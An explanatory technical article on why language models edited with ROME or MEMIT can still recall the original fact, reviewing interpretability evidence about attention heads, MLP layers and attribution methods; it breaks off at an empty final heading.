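# How language models can still recall a fact after its MLP layers have been edited: attention heads and other routes

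## How a model recalls a fact, and what an MLP edit changes

Knowledge editing techniques change single facts in a trained language model without retraining it. Two widely used methods, ROME and MEMIT, rewrite a few weight matrices in the model's MLP layers, where their developers had located much of the model's factual memory. The edited model usually gives the new answer, but in some contexts it still gives the old one. One possible reason is that the model can also retrieve the old answer through parts the edit didn't change, such as its attention heads.

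In *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025) edit LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to name a new US president. The edited model completes "The President of the United States is" with the new name. But when the question "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" comes before the same words, the model goes back to Joe Biden. The researchers call this superficial editing.

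Researchers write a fact as a triple (s, r, o): a subject (the United States), a relation (has as president) and an object (Joe Biden). An edit is meant to replace the original object o with a new object o*. The model still seems to encode the original object after many of these edits. In *The Truth Beneath the Tokens*, Baser, Yeo and colleagues (2026) recovered the original answer for about 80% of held-out edited facts by adding a learned prefix to the prompt, without changing the edited weights. In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov and colleagues (2026) likewise conclude that the original facts remain encoded after ROME and MEMIT edits. These results leave open where in the model the original facts remain and how the model retrieves them.

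### A layer is a sum

A language model of the GPT type splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector for each token position. The vector passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds two things to it:

x_l = x_(l−1) + a_l + m_l

Here x_l is the vector after layer l, a_l is the output of the layer's attention heads and m_l is the output of its MLP. Some models, GPT-J among them, compute the two side by side and others compute attention first, but the sum has the same form. Written out over all L layers, it becomes

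x_L = x_0 + (a_1 + … + a_L) + (m_1 + … + m_L)

where x_0 is the token's starting vector. Interpretability researchers call this running total the residual stream. Most of what follows depends on its being a sum. An edit to one MLP changes one term directly, and it changes other terms only so far as later layers compute them from the changed one.

An attention head moves information between positions. It assigns a weight to the current token and each earlier one, which determines how much information comes from each. It multiplies each token's vector by a fixed value-output matrix, which determines what the head writes, and adds the weighted total to the current position. An MLP layer works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix, the output matrix. For the model to use an earlier name at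 the end of a prompt, attention has to carry the information there.

The last subject token and the last token of the prompt matter more than the other positions. In "The Space Needle is in downtown", the last subject token is the final token of "Space Needle". A position can draw only on itself and earlier ones, so this is the first position where the model has the whole name. The model predicts the next word from the vector at the last position, "downtown".

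In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, the paper that introduced ROME, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) measured how much each token position contributes to recalling a fact. They ran 1,000 factual prompts through GPT-2 XL with noise added to the subject, which lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Then they restored one internal vector at a time to its original value. Restoring the vector at the last subject token in layer 15 of 48 recovered 8.7 points. At that token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points and restoring attention outputs only 1.6, while attention mattered more at the last position in the prompt. They proposed that middle MLP layers store facts about a subject and that attention in higher layers copies the result to the end of the prompt.

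If attention heads only copy information, changing what the MLP layers write at the last subject token should be enough to change the answer everywhere. It may not be enough if some heads also add knowledge stored in their own weights.

### What ROME and MEMIT rewrite

ROME and MEMIT are locate-then-edit methods. They pick the layers thought to hold a fact and compute a small weight change there. ROME changes the output matrix W of one MLP layer. Meng and colleagues treat W as a store of keys and values. The input vector k is a key that roughly represents the subject, and the output vector v is a value that represents what the model knows about that subject, so Wk ≈ v.

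The edit needs one new pair. For the key k*, ROME takes the vector that enters W at the last subject token, averaged over texts in which short random passages precede the subject. For the value v*, it searches by gradient descent for an MLP output at that token that makes the model predict o*, with a penalty for disturbing what the model predicts after "[subject] is a". Then it sets

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, with Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

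The matrix C, which Meng and colleagues estimate from Wikipedia text, records which directions ordinary keys occupy, so that the change disturbs them as little as possible. The change is a column times a row, which makes it a matrix of rank one. Its effect on any key k is easy to work out:

Ŵk = Wk + s(k)(v* − Wk*), where s(k) = ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

For the stored key, s(k) is 1 and the matrix returns exactly v*. For an unrelated key, s(k) should be close to 0 and the output barely changes. For a key in between, the edit is partly applied.

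The search for v* runs through the whole network, with every other weight in place. It stops at a value strong enough to make the model predict o* rather than o on the prompts used in the search, despite whatever the rest of the model adds in favour of o. A successful edit therefore shows that the new value outweighs those contributions on prompts of that kind, not that they are absent. Success at one layer also doesn't prove that the fact was originally stored there. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) cites work by Hase and colleagues in which edits succeeded at places other than those that locating methods had identified.

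MEMIT, which Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, handles thousands of facts at once and spreads the change over several layers (layers 3 to 8 in GPT-J). It first computes, for each fact, the vector that the last subject token ought to have after the highest of these layers. Then it works upward. Layer 3 supplies a sixth of the missing difference, layer 4 a fifth of what remains, and so on until layer 8 supplies the rest. The change at each layer is

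Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

where K₁ holds the keys of the new facts, R is the gap between the wanted values and what the old weights return, and C₀ does the job that C does in ROME.

Neither method changes any attention weights, and MEMIT in GPT-J also leaves every MLP above layer 8 unchanged. PMET (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023) optimises attention outputs during its search, but it too changes only MLP weights.

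### How researchers score an edit

There are three standard measures of an edit's success. Suppose an edit is meant to change a model's answer for Michael Jordan's sport from basketball to baseball. Efficacy measures whether the model gives the new answer on the edit prompt itself, "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". Generalization measures whether it does so on paraphrases, such as "What is Michael Jordan's sport?" Specificity measures whether the model preserves facts the edit should not change, such as that Kobe Bryant plays basketball.

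On CounterFact, the set of 21,919 false facts that Meng and colleagues built to test ROME, an edit counts as effective if the model gives o* a higher probability than o. By that standard, ROME in GPT-2 XL scored 100% on efficacy and 96.4% on paraphrases. On neighbouring subjects it scored 75.4%, against 78.1% for the unedited model. These are good scores, but efficacy only compares the two probabilities, so an edit can count as effective even if o keeps a good deal of probability. None of the three tests puts the original object's name before the question, so an edit can pass all of them and still fail as the president edit did.

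### Four ways of looking inside

To find out where an answer comes from, researchers need to inspect or disturb the terms of the sum. The simplest tool is the logit lens, which multiplies an internal vector x by W_U, the matrix the model uses for its final prediction, and turns the result into probabilities, softmax(W_U x). Researchers can use it to track how "Seattle" rises in the ranking from layer to layer, or to see which words rank highest for a single head's output. Geva and colleagues warn that the lens only approximates what a vector encodes, especially in early layers. It also doesn't show whether the model later uses the information present in the vector.

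Ablation directly tests whether the model uses a component. The experimenter sets the output of a head or a layer to zero and runs the model again. If the probability of the answer o falls, the component was helping the model produce it.

Attention blocking is more selective. Geva and colleagues' version, attention knockout, sets chosen entries of the attention mask to minus infinity, so that the last position gives zero weight to, for example, the subject tokens. The heads still operate on every other pair of positions. Because information might cross in a neighbouring layer, Geva and colleagues block a window of layers at once, nine in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J. Information that crossed in layers before the window can still get through.

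Patching copies a vector from one run of the model into another. The noise-and-restore experiment on GPT-2 XL was a form of patching. Xie and colleagues instead copy a vector from the run that includes the misleading question into the run without that question, to see whether the vector alone can bring back the original object.

### Routes around the edit

An alternative recall route is a path to the original object that does not depend on the changed output of the edited weights. The residual sum suggests where to look for one.

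An attention head may read information about the subject from a layer below the edited one, where the edit has no effect. *WilKE* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2024) describes how this could arise. For the prompt "Thor is affiliated with the", the main information about "Avengers" might come from an MLP three layers below the one where the model shows no sign of it, and an editing method that always changes a preset layer would miss it. In GPT-J, ROME leaves more layers where this can happen than MEMIT, which starts editing at layer 3.

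A head may also draw on tokens other than the last subject token. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) sorts the heads that act on the last position into subject heads, relation heads and mixed heads, according to which words they attend to. Given "plays the sport of", relation heads promote many sports at once. They would still promote basketball after Jordan's edit, but presumably baseball and tennis too, so they seem unlikely to restore the original object on their own.

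Some components above the edit also have weights that still map the subject to the original object. Geva and colleagues found attention heads that do this, mostly in upper layers. When a subject's token is passed through such a head's value-output matrix, the right attribute appears among the top words. As long as the vector in later layers still identifies the subject, the head can write the original object regardless of what the edited MLP has added.

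MLP layers can do the same, and the evidence for this is more direct. *Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) discusses an edit that changes the capital of Spain from Madrid to Hartford. The edited model answers Hartford when asked directly for Spain's capital, but still answers Madrid when asked for the capital of the country where Pablo Picasso holds citizenship. In unedited GPT-J, the logit lens showed the unnamed middle term (Spain, in this example) peaking at the last position in layers 15 to 17, and the final answer peaking only in layers 21 to 24. Suppressing the middle term in the MLP outputs of layers 17 to 21 lowered the answer's probability. Recall seemed to happen a second time, in later layers and at a different position.

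If that's right, an edit to lower layers should work when the edited fact comes first in the chain and fail when it comes second. With PMET as the editor, accuracy was 64.29% on questions where the edited fact came first and 2.93% where it came second, compared with 50.62% and 41.72% for the unedited model. On a larger set of questions with the edited fact at the end, GPT-J still gave the original answer 41.85% of the time after PMET, compared with 44.27% before any edit. When Zhang and colleagues also edited deeper MLP layers, using two-step prompts, the share of original answers fell to 24.25% and the share of new answers rose from 6.52% to 33.38%.

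The edit never fired because the name "Spain" isn't in the prompt, so the edited weights never receive their key, but this doesn't explain where Madrid came from. A control run by Zhang and colleagues helps explain it. Using the same two-step prompts to edit the shallow layers again gave 15.07% accuracy, against 28.38% for the full method, so the gain came from editing the deeper weights. All these measurements are on GPT-J and on questions with two or more steps, so they don't show that the same layers bring back an original answer when the prompt names the subject.

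### Copying, and edits that fire weakly

The Biden example is less clear than the Picasso one because its prompt contains the words "Joe Biden", and some attention heads copy text from the prompt. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes the best-known kind, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and promotes whatever followed it. A head that copies "Joe Biden" from the question bypasses the edited weights, but it isn't recalling a fact, because it would copy an invented name the same way.

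It takes some care to tell whether a head is copying an answer from the prompt or recalling a learned one. *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (2023) separates memory heads, which favour the learned answer, from in-context heads, which favour an answer stated in the prompt. Scaling down a memory head switched more than 80% of predictions to the stated answer. But where a head attends is not enough to identify its type, because Ortu and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, found that heads supporting the remembered fact also attended mainly to the false word in the prompt. Heads may also be less specialised in newer models, since Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025) found much less specialisation when they repeated Ortu and colleagues' experiment on Llama 3.1 8B.

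The original answer can also return without any other route, because the edit itself has only a weak effect when s(k) in the ROME formula is small. *Keys to Robust Edits* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) measured essentially this quantity in LLaMA-2 on 100 CounterFact samples. Rephrasing the subject (such as "Republic of Slovenia" for "Slovenia") or shuffling its tokens generally lowered it from 1.0 to below 0.4, sometimes to the level of a random key. Adding 512 tokens of unrelated text gave values between 0.2 and 0.9.

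At 0.3, the edited matrix returns its old output plus only 30% of the intended correction, so the model can still produce the original object through the weights that the edit changed. Yan and colleagues go further and argue that an edit offsets the old value but never removes it. The return of the original answer is therefore evidence of another route only if the edited layer output its new value on the prompt where the edit failed, or if the experimenter can trace the original object to another component.

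## Evidence from blocking attention: upper-layer heads extract the answer

An attention head can restore an edited-out answer only if its weights store that answer or it passes on information from which a later layer can derive it. The case that head weights store answers comes largely from Geva and colleagues, who studied unedited models. They took prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by" from CounterFact and kept those that each model completed correctly (1,209 for GPT-2 XL and 1,199 for GPT-J). Their results therefore describe successful recall and may not apply to facts that a model recalls unreliably.

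### Cutting the last position off from the subject

Before a head copies anything, it computes a score for every token in the prompt, adds a mask, and turns the results into weights that sum to 1:

weight on token j = exp(score_j + mask_j) / Σ_i exp(score_i + mask_i)

The attention mask is normally 0 for the current and earlier tokens. When attention knockout changes it to minus infinity for one of them, the remaining tokens share the weight that token would have had, so the head still produces an output, but only from those tokens.

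Geva and colleagues stopped the last position from attending to any subject token across a window of layers, and measured how much the answer's probability fell relative to an undisturbed run. They repeated this for windows at different depths. The probability fell by up to 60% when the window was in the middle-upper layers.

Part of that fall is unrelated to the subject. Models of this kind depend heavily on the first token of a prompt, whatever it is, and many prompts begin with the subject. When the researchers left the first token visible, blocking the subject lowered the probability by up to 40%. This figure is more reliable, but it may be a little low because one of the subject's tokens stays visible in prompts that begin with the subject.

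In GPT-2 XL, blocking attention to the last subject token typically reduced the answer's probability by 50% to 100%. When that token stayed visible and all the other subject tokens were blocked, the model usually kept its prediction. This favors ROME and MEMIT, since most of the subject information passes through the position where their edits take effect.

The late transfer from subject to last position has also been found in other models. In *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow*, Endy, Grosbard and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on 672 CounterFact facts that all their main models answered correctly. They tested GPT-2 and Mamba models. Mamba models have no attention heads, but researchers can write the way they pass information between tokens as attention weights and block it in the same way. Blocking the transfer from the subject in the later-middle layers lowered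 the answer's probability in every model, and Llama 3 and Mistral behaved like GPT-2.

Knockout misses whatever crosses below the window of blocked layers. Within the window, it shows only that something important crosses, which could be the answer ("Apple") or just the subject's name ("Beats Music").

### What the subject's vector contains

To see what information attention could carry from the subject, Geva and colleagues applied the logit lens to the last subject token and took the 50 top-ranked words. They then measured the attributes rate, the share of these words that appear in Wikipedia paragraphs mentioning the subject, leaving out common words. For "Iron Man", the top words at layer 40 of GPT-2 XL include Marvel, Ultron and Stark. The rate rises to nearly 50% in the upper layers, compared with 4.1% for the average of the subject's raw token embeddings.

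Most of this enrichment comes from early MLP layers. Zeroing the outputs of ten consecutive early MLP layers at the last subject token lowered the attributes rate at layer 40 by about 88% on average. Doing the same to attention layers lowered it by less than 30%. The attributes rate counts any related word, so it shows where associations in general come from, not necessarily the requested fact.

### Heads that write the answer

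Geva and colleagues define an extraction event as a case where the top-ranked word in a layer's output at the last position is the word the model goes on to predict. In GPT-2 XL, 68.2% of queries had such an event in at least one attention layer, and 31.3% had one in at least one MLP layer. The figures for GPT-J were 76.7% and 41%. When they blocked attention to the subject in GPT-2 XL, the rate for attention layers dropped from 68.2% to 30.2%.

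The attention and MLP figures overlap. In 17.4% of cases an MLP layer repeated an answer that attention had already extracted, and in another 10.2% an MLP layer extracted the answer when attention had not. These two numbers nearly add up to the MLP figure of 31.3%, so they are presumably shares of all queries. If so, some attention or MLP layer produced the answer in about 78% of queries, and in the rest no single layer's output ranked the answer first.

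At the moment of extraction, the answer's average rank was about 1,000 in the subject's vector and 1 in the attention output, so the attention layers weren't just forwarding the most prominent word in that vector. Extraction still depended on enrichment. When the researchers fed the attention layers subject vectors from much lower in the network, the extraction rate fell by up to 50%. So the heads often need what the MLP layers have written, which an edit can change.

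### Facts in the weights of heads

So far a head could simply be a good filter, picking out the right attribute from a vector that the MLP layers had filled. Geva and colleagues therefore looked at the heads' weights with no prompt at all. For each head they computed

G(t, w) = e_t · W_VO · e_w

where e_t and e_w are the embeddings of two words and W_VO is the head's value-output matrix. A high G(t, w) means that a head attending to the bare word t would promote the word w. They counted a match if the correct answer was among the ten highest-scoring words for any token of the subject.

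At least one head had such a match for 30.2% of extraction events in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J. In GPT-2 XL, the matches involved 150 of the model's 1,200 heads, mostly in layers 24 to 45. One head in layer 37 links "iPod" to Apple. Seven heads each extracted the answer for at least a tenth of the queries, and their weights link hundreds of pairs, such as Helsinki and Finnish or Korea and Seoul.

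Some of these links are loose associations rather than facts. For the theologian Philippus van Limborch, the matching head links the token "van" to "Amsterdam", "Dutch" and "Holland", so it would presumably favour Amsterdam for anyone with a Dutch surname.

Why this matters for editing follows from the arithmetic. Take a head above the edited layer that attends to the last subject token with weight α. If x is the vector it would have read before the edit and δ is the change that the edit causes there, the head now writes

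α(x + δ)W_VO = αxW_VO + αδW_VO

Ignoring normalisation and any change in α, the term αxW_VO is what the head wrote before the edit. If that term promoted the original object, it still does, and the edit works only because δ promotes the new object more strongly. The residual stream is a sum, so x also includes the subject's own embedding. A link from the bare name to the original object can therefore survive even if the edit replaces everything the MLP layer used to add.

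These results don't prove that the head weights are enough for recall. About 70% of the extraction events in GPT-2 XL had no match. A match only required a place in the top ten, while the model has to rank the answer first, and a head in the running model reads an enriched vector rather than a bare embedding. The researchers also did not remove the early MLP contribution and show that the matching heads could recall the fact without it. The closest experiment used early subject vectors, and extraction was much worse.

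### Or do the heads only carry the name?

In *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024) explain this transfer of information differently. They think the heads mainly carry the subject's name to the last position, where a later MLP layer turns it into the answer.

The main experiment used GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers, and 225 prompts made from 15 countries and 15 templates such as "As we all know, the capital of X is". Two heads mattered most for the answer, one in layer 9 and one in layer 10. Both attend to the country and write its name at the last position. After layer 9, the logit lens ranks the country above its capital. The capital overtakes the country in layer 10, but only after that layer's MLP adds its output.

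Yet when the MLP output is read on its own through the logit lens, it gives both the country and the capital a probability of about zero. Lv and colleagues explain this by splitting the output into scaled copies of the layer's inputs plus a constant vector b, which they estimated by regression over the prompts. The part of b that lies in the plane of the country's and the capital's output vectors closely matches the direction from country to capital, with a cosine similarity of 0.946. Adding b therefore moves the running total away from "France" and towards "Paris", even though b itself does not decode to either word.

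That number leaves out everything in b outside the plane, and the same similarity is only 0.361 for the whole MLP output. The same b applies to all 15 countries, so it can't contain a list of their capitals. It would have to be a general shift from countries to capitals, with the individual pairings already present in how the model arranges its word vectors.

Still, the extraction rates would miss an MLP layer that works this way, because the answer isn't the top word in its output. The 31.3% rate for MLP layers in GPT-2 XL may therefore be too low, and the gap between attention and MLP layers too wide.

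The two accounts conflict less than they first appear to, because Lv and colleagues also found that the head in layer 9 links countries to capitals in its own weights. Applying the head's value-output matrix to the country's vector ranks the correct capital among the top five words, and even applying it to the raw embedding yields some capitals. Lv and colleagues call this a partial application of the capital-finding function. The head was inactive on their other task, matching products to developers. They report a similar division of roles in Llama-2-7B, but found an exception in one OPT-1.3B example, where the late MLP layer shifted the model from "England" towards "not" rather than "London".

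Yan and Jia (2025), in *Promote, Suppress, Iterate*, found more support for name-carrying in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct. They asked the models to list three cities in a country, three songs by an artist or three films with an actor. In the middle layers, attention output at the last position mostly promoted the subject's name, while MLP layers from the middle upwards promoted all the valid answers. When they blocked attention to the subject, the MLP layers promoted the answers less, as one would expect if those layers use the name. Attention also promoted answers directly, most clearly for cities. Yan and Jia warn that they can't cleanly separate an MLP layer that recalls an answer from one that amplifies an answer already in the residual stream.

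How much of the extraction attention does also depends on the language of the prompt. In *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?*, Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues (2024) measured extraction events in two multilingual GPT-type models, XGLM and EuroLLM. Attention did most of the extracting for English prompts, but for most other languages MLP layers often produced the answer without any earlier extraction by attention. Fierro and colleagues conclude that editing methods should also address the later MLP layers.

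### What each account predicts after an edit

Suppose ROME has edited a model to change France's capital from Paris to Lyon, and the edited layer outputs its new value in full. The later layers can probably still identify the subject as France, especially because ROME's search for that value penalises changes to what the model predicts after "France is a". The model's answer then depends on how it recalls capitals.

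The edit works best when an attention head only filters what the early MLP layers wrote about France. The head should then extract Lyon rather than Paris, unless the edit has only a weak effect. If the head's own weights link France to Paris, its output at the last position should still favour Paris in the edited model, even if the experimenter zeroes the late MLP layers.

If the heads carry the name, their output should contain "France", not "Paris". The late MLP layers at the last position would then produce "Paris", and zeroing those layers should remove it. Zeroing the heads can't show whether they carry the name or the answer. It would weaken "Paris" either way, because the MLP layers can't use a name that never reaches them.

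The two accounts also call for different edits. Rewriting the value-output matrices of attention heads should help where those weights hold the original object. Where a late MLP layer produces the object, the rewrite should do little unless it also stops the heads from passing the name on. Otherwise an editor would have to change the late MLP layer, as Zhang and colleagues did when their deeper edits lowered the share of original answers to two-step questions. Their result fits the name-carrying account, although the name in their prompts comes from an earlier reasoning step and not from the text.

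### Early attention in newer models

The findings about heads so far concern the upper layers and the last position. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) studied the last subject token, where enrichment takes place. They compared 17 models from the GPT, LLaMA, Qwen and DeepSeek families, using 100 correctly answered CounterFact prompts for each model.

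The first experiment was the noise-and-restore test. In GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-3.2-1B, restoring early MLP outputs helped most. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B and a Qwen-based model from DeepSeek, restoring early attention outputs had an unusually large effect. The second experiment restored the subject's vector but held either attention or MLP outputs at their noisy values in the layers where the effects were most concentrated, then measured how much of the recovery disappeared.

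| Model | Recovery lost with noisy MLP output | Recovery lost with noisy attention |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 70% | 31% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 89% | 11% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 84% | 8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 84% | 0% |

By this measure, MLP layers matter most in all four models, and attention matters least in the Qwen-based ones. Choe and colleagues argue that the test understates attention because information can bypass a single disturbed layer. They therefore zeroed the attention or MLP output of five consecutive layers at the last subject token, and measured the effect with a version of the attributes rate that also accepts near-synonyms. Zeroing early attention caused a large drop in this rate in the Qwen-based models. They conclude that early attention contributes more to recall than MLP layers do in these models, and that edits to these models should target attention.

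The conclusion is stronger than the evidence. Zeroing five attention layers at the last subject token removes everything that the heads bring there, including information about the earlier parts of the subject's name. A model that no longer recognises the subject will fail to recall the subject's attributes, wherever they are stored. Choe and colleagues partly addressed this objection by repeating the restoration test on 100 prompts with single-token subjects, which have no earlier name tokens to combine, and the Qwen pattern remained. Early attention is evidently important in these models, but it is still unclear whether its weights store facts or supply something that the MLP layers need.

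The models also don't divide neatly by family. LLaMA-3.2-3B depended on early attention in the zeroing test, and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen-based model from DeepSeek gave inconsistent results. Neither the size of the MLP layers, the number of heads, the type of attention nor the vocabulary explained the differences.

Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, studied whole layers, without separating attention from MLP output. They ran 2,000 CounterFact prompts through each of two models, LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. For each prompt, they looked for the lowest layer at which they could freeze the subject's vector, feeding it unchanged to all higher layers, without losing the answer. On average, this was layer 4.61 of 32 in LLaMA and 7.97 of 36 in Qwen.

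Hochman and colleagues then searched for the layers that the answer needed by replacing the vectors at all other layers with those from a different subject (for example, Bill Gates instead of Angela Merkel). For 80.1% of facts in LLaMA and 82.7% in Qwen, they found a second set of layers that could also produce the answer. These alternative sets ended much later, on average at layer 13.93 in LLaMA and 18.06 in Qwen. A model with such alternatives could in principle rebuild the original answer above an edited layer. But the researchers found them by intervening on the model, and they say it is unclear whether the model uses them in a normal run.

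Another of their tests is relevant to heads that read the subject below an edited layer. They gave the higher layers the finished subject vector, but filled the lower layers with another subject's vectors. LLaMA then missed the answer for 44.5% of facts, and Qwen for 56.05%. For those facts, later positions must also have taken information from the subject before its vector was finished, and an edit at a higher layer could not change that information. The information may have been only the subject's name. In about 15% of all the layer sets, some of the necessary information left the subject at layer 0, where the model can hardly have worked out the answer yet.

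## Evidence from splitting predictions by head: what the relation words contribute

A subject such as "Michael Jordan" could lead to basketball, Chicago or the United States, so the answer also depends on the relation words. Geva and colleagues measured how much these words matter by stopping the last position from attending to any earlier token outside the subject. In GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, this lowered the answer's probability by 35% to 45%. The effect peaked at lower layers than the effect of blocking the subject, whether the prompt put the subject or the relation first.

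The figure is approximate. The last word of a prompt usually belongs to the relation and was not blocked, so the blocking removed only part of the relation. But some prompts begin with relation words, and blocking those also hides the first token, which may exaggerate the drop, as it did for the subject.

Geva and colleagues think the last position uses the relation to pick the right attribute out of the subject's vector. But the probability would also fall if the relation words promoted answers directly, for example by making every sport more likely. If the relation only selects an attribute, then after an edit the original object has to come from somewhere that holds information about the subject. Relation words that promote answers directly, however, might bring back the original object without using the edited position.

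### Splitting a score by head and token

A model gives every word a score, called a logit, before it computes probabilities. The logit of a word w is the final vector at the last position multiplied by u_w, the column of W_U for that word. Since the final vector is a sum, the logit is too, with one term for each attention head and MLP layer. The model normalises the vector before this multiplication, but researchers can treat that step as a fixed scaling factor. They call splitting the logit into these terms direct logit attribution.

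In *Summing Up the Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda go one step further. A head's output is itself a sum over the tokens it attends to, so each token j has its own share of what the head adds to the logit of w:

share of token j = α_j · x_j W_VO u_w

Here α_j is the head's attention weight on token j, and x_j is the vector the head reads there. Summing the shares separately over the subject's tokens and the relation's tokens gives how much each part of the prompt contributes through that head.

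The method counts only what a component writes directly and misses its effects on later components. A relation token's vector may already contain information about the subject, because attention in lower layers moves information between tokens.

Chughtai and colleagues applied this to Pythia-2.8b, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters. They wrote 106 prompts by hand, such as "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", covering ten relations. They kept only prompts where the right answer was among the model's ten highest-scoring words, and it usually came first.

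### What each component adds

For a given relation, Chughtai and colleagues call a head a subject head if its contribution from the subject's tokens is more than ten times its contribution from the relation's tokens. One such head, in layer 22, attends to "Michael Jordan" and promotes "basketball". It attends to the name just as strongly when the prompt is about something else, such as Jordan's country.

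A relation head meets the opposite condition. On the Jordan prompt, the strongest relation head ranks soccer, tennis and football above basketball, which comes about thirtieth. When the researchers swapped the outputs of the top five relation heads between prompts about different athletes, the model did no worse on average.

All other heads count as mixed. Another head in layer 22 adds 0.40 to the logit of "basketball" from Jordan's name and 1.03 from the relation words. The relation words alone add slightly more to "games" (1.08), but with the name included, the head adds more to "basketball" (1.43) than to "games" (1.35). The cutoff of ten is somewhat arbitrary, as the researchers say, though *How Do LLMs Acquire New Knowledge?* (2025) reuses the classification to study how models learn new facts.

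The MLP layers at the last position act much like relation heads. For the country of the Eiffel Tower, their combined output ranks Niger first. Across the dataset, subject heads contribute 18% of the correct answer's logit, relation heads 24%, mixed heads 27% and MLP layers 30%. These shares exclude several components that lower that logit.

Relations differ greatly from one another, which the shares don't show. Chughtai and colleagues removed each group's direct contribution and measured how much the loss increased. Loss is higher when the model gives the right answer a lower probability. They left the indirect effects in place because other components often compensate for a missing one.

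| Relation | Subject heads | Relation heads | Mixed heads | MLP layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| plays the sport of | 17% | 254% | 346% | 483% |
| is in the country of | 250% | 710% | 375% | 207% |
| has the primary macronutrient of | 191% | 11% | 69% | 189% |

Removing the relation heads raises the loss a lot because it makes every sport less likely relative to words that aren't sports. That doesn't mean the heads help the model choose basketball over baseball, which is the choice that matters after an edit.

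### A worked example

Suppose ROME changes Jordan's sport from basketball to baseball. The model prefers the original object o to the new object o* if this difference is positive:

logit(o) − logit(o*) = Σ_c [c(o) − c(o*)]

The sum runs over all components, and c(o) is the amount a component adds to the logit of o. A component that adds the same amount to both objects contributes zero to the sum. The numbers in this table are invented.

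| Component | Basketball, before | Baseball, before | Basketball, after | Baseball, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | 3.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 4.5 |
| Relation heads | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Mixed heads | 3.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| MLP layers at the last position | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Total | 11.0 | 7.0 | 9.5 | 13.5 |

Before the edit, basketball leads by 4, which makes it about 55 times as likely as baseball (e⁴ ≈ 55). Afterwards, baseball leads by 4. Most of this shift of 8 comes from an increase in baseball's score, since basketball's score only falls from 11 to 9.5.

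Suppose a prompt refers to Jordan by a different form of his name, and the edit applies at only 0.3 of its full strength. If the contributions shrink in proportion, the edit moves the difference by 2.4 instead of 8. Basketball stays ahead by 1.6, which makes it about five times as likely as baseball.

The answer can also change from baseball to basketball with the edit at full strength. Suppose a sentence about the Chicago Bulls comes before the question, and a mixed head that attends to "Bulls" adds 4.5 to basketball and nothing to baseball. Basketball then leads 14.0 to 13.5. If the relation heads doubled their output instead, both sports would gain 2.5 and baseball would keep its lead.

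Measurements on edited models partly match this picture. In *The Anatomy of an Edit*, Cao, Wang and Schütze (2026) used a related attribution method to compare each layer's contributions before and after edits in GPT-2 XL and LLaMA2-7B. They tested four editing methods, including ROME and MEMIT. In successful edits, most of the gain for the new object came through attention in middle to late layers, even though ROME and MEMIT don't change attention weights. Attention and MLP layers in the middle of the network also suppressed the original object. The invented table leaves out this effect for MLP layers, so it may overstate how much support the original object keeps. However, these results are averages over successful edits, which can hide a large surviving contribution to a particular fact.

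### Can relation words bring back the original object?

A relation head of the kind found in Pythia-2.8b can't bring back the original object by itself, since it promotes the new one too, but it can still affect which of them the model outputs. Chughtai and colleagues found that each relation head promotes some answers more than others, in much the same order for every subject. If a head promotes basketball more than baseball, it makes the model a little more likely to return to basketball after Jordan's edit, but it would promote basketball just as much in a prompt about Babe Ruth.

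Mixed heads are better candidates because they also attend to the subject. The information they take from the last subject token includes the edit's change, but their own weights may still link the subject's name to the original object, as Geva and colleagues found for some upper-layer heads. The information they take from the relation words can also depend on the subject. When Chughtai and colleagues stopped the earlier relation tokens from attending to the subject, the right answer usually ranked lower in the mixed heads' output from the relation words. On the Colosseum prompt, Italy fell from first to 78th for one head and from first to 16th for another. In a few cases the rank stayed the same or improved.

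In the larger Pythia-6.9b, even heads that attended only to the relation words often favoured the right answer. One promoted basketball for Michael Jordan and soccer for David Beckham, but stopped when the researchers blocked attention from the relation words to the name. The model's representations of the relation words evidently contained information about the player. So the argument that relation heads favour neither the old object nor the new one may not hold in larger models.

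Whether this information would help the model recall the original object after an edit depends on the layer at which it reaches the relation words. Information that reaches them above the edited layer would include the new object along with whatever remains of the old one, while information that reaches them below it would include only what the model had computed by then, which might be little more than the name. Chughtai and colleagues didn't edit any models, so their results don't show which happens.

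### The relation as a selector

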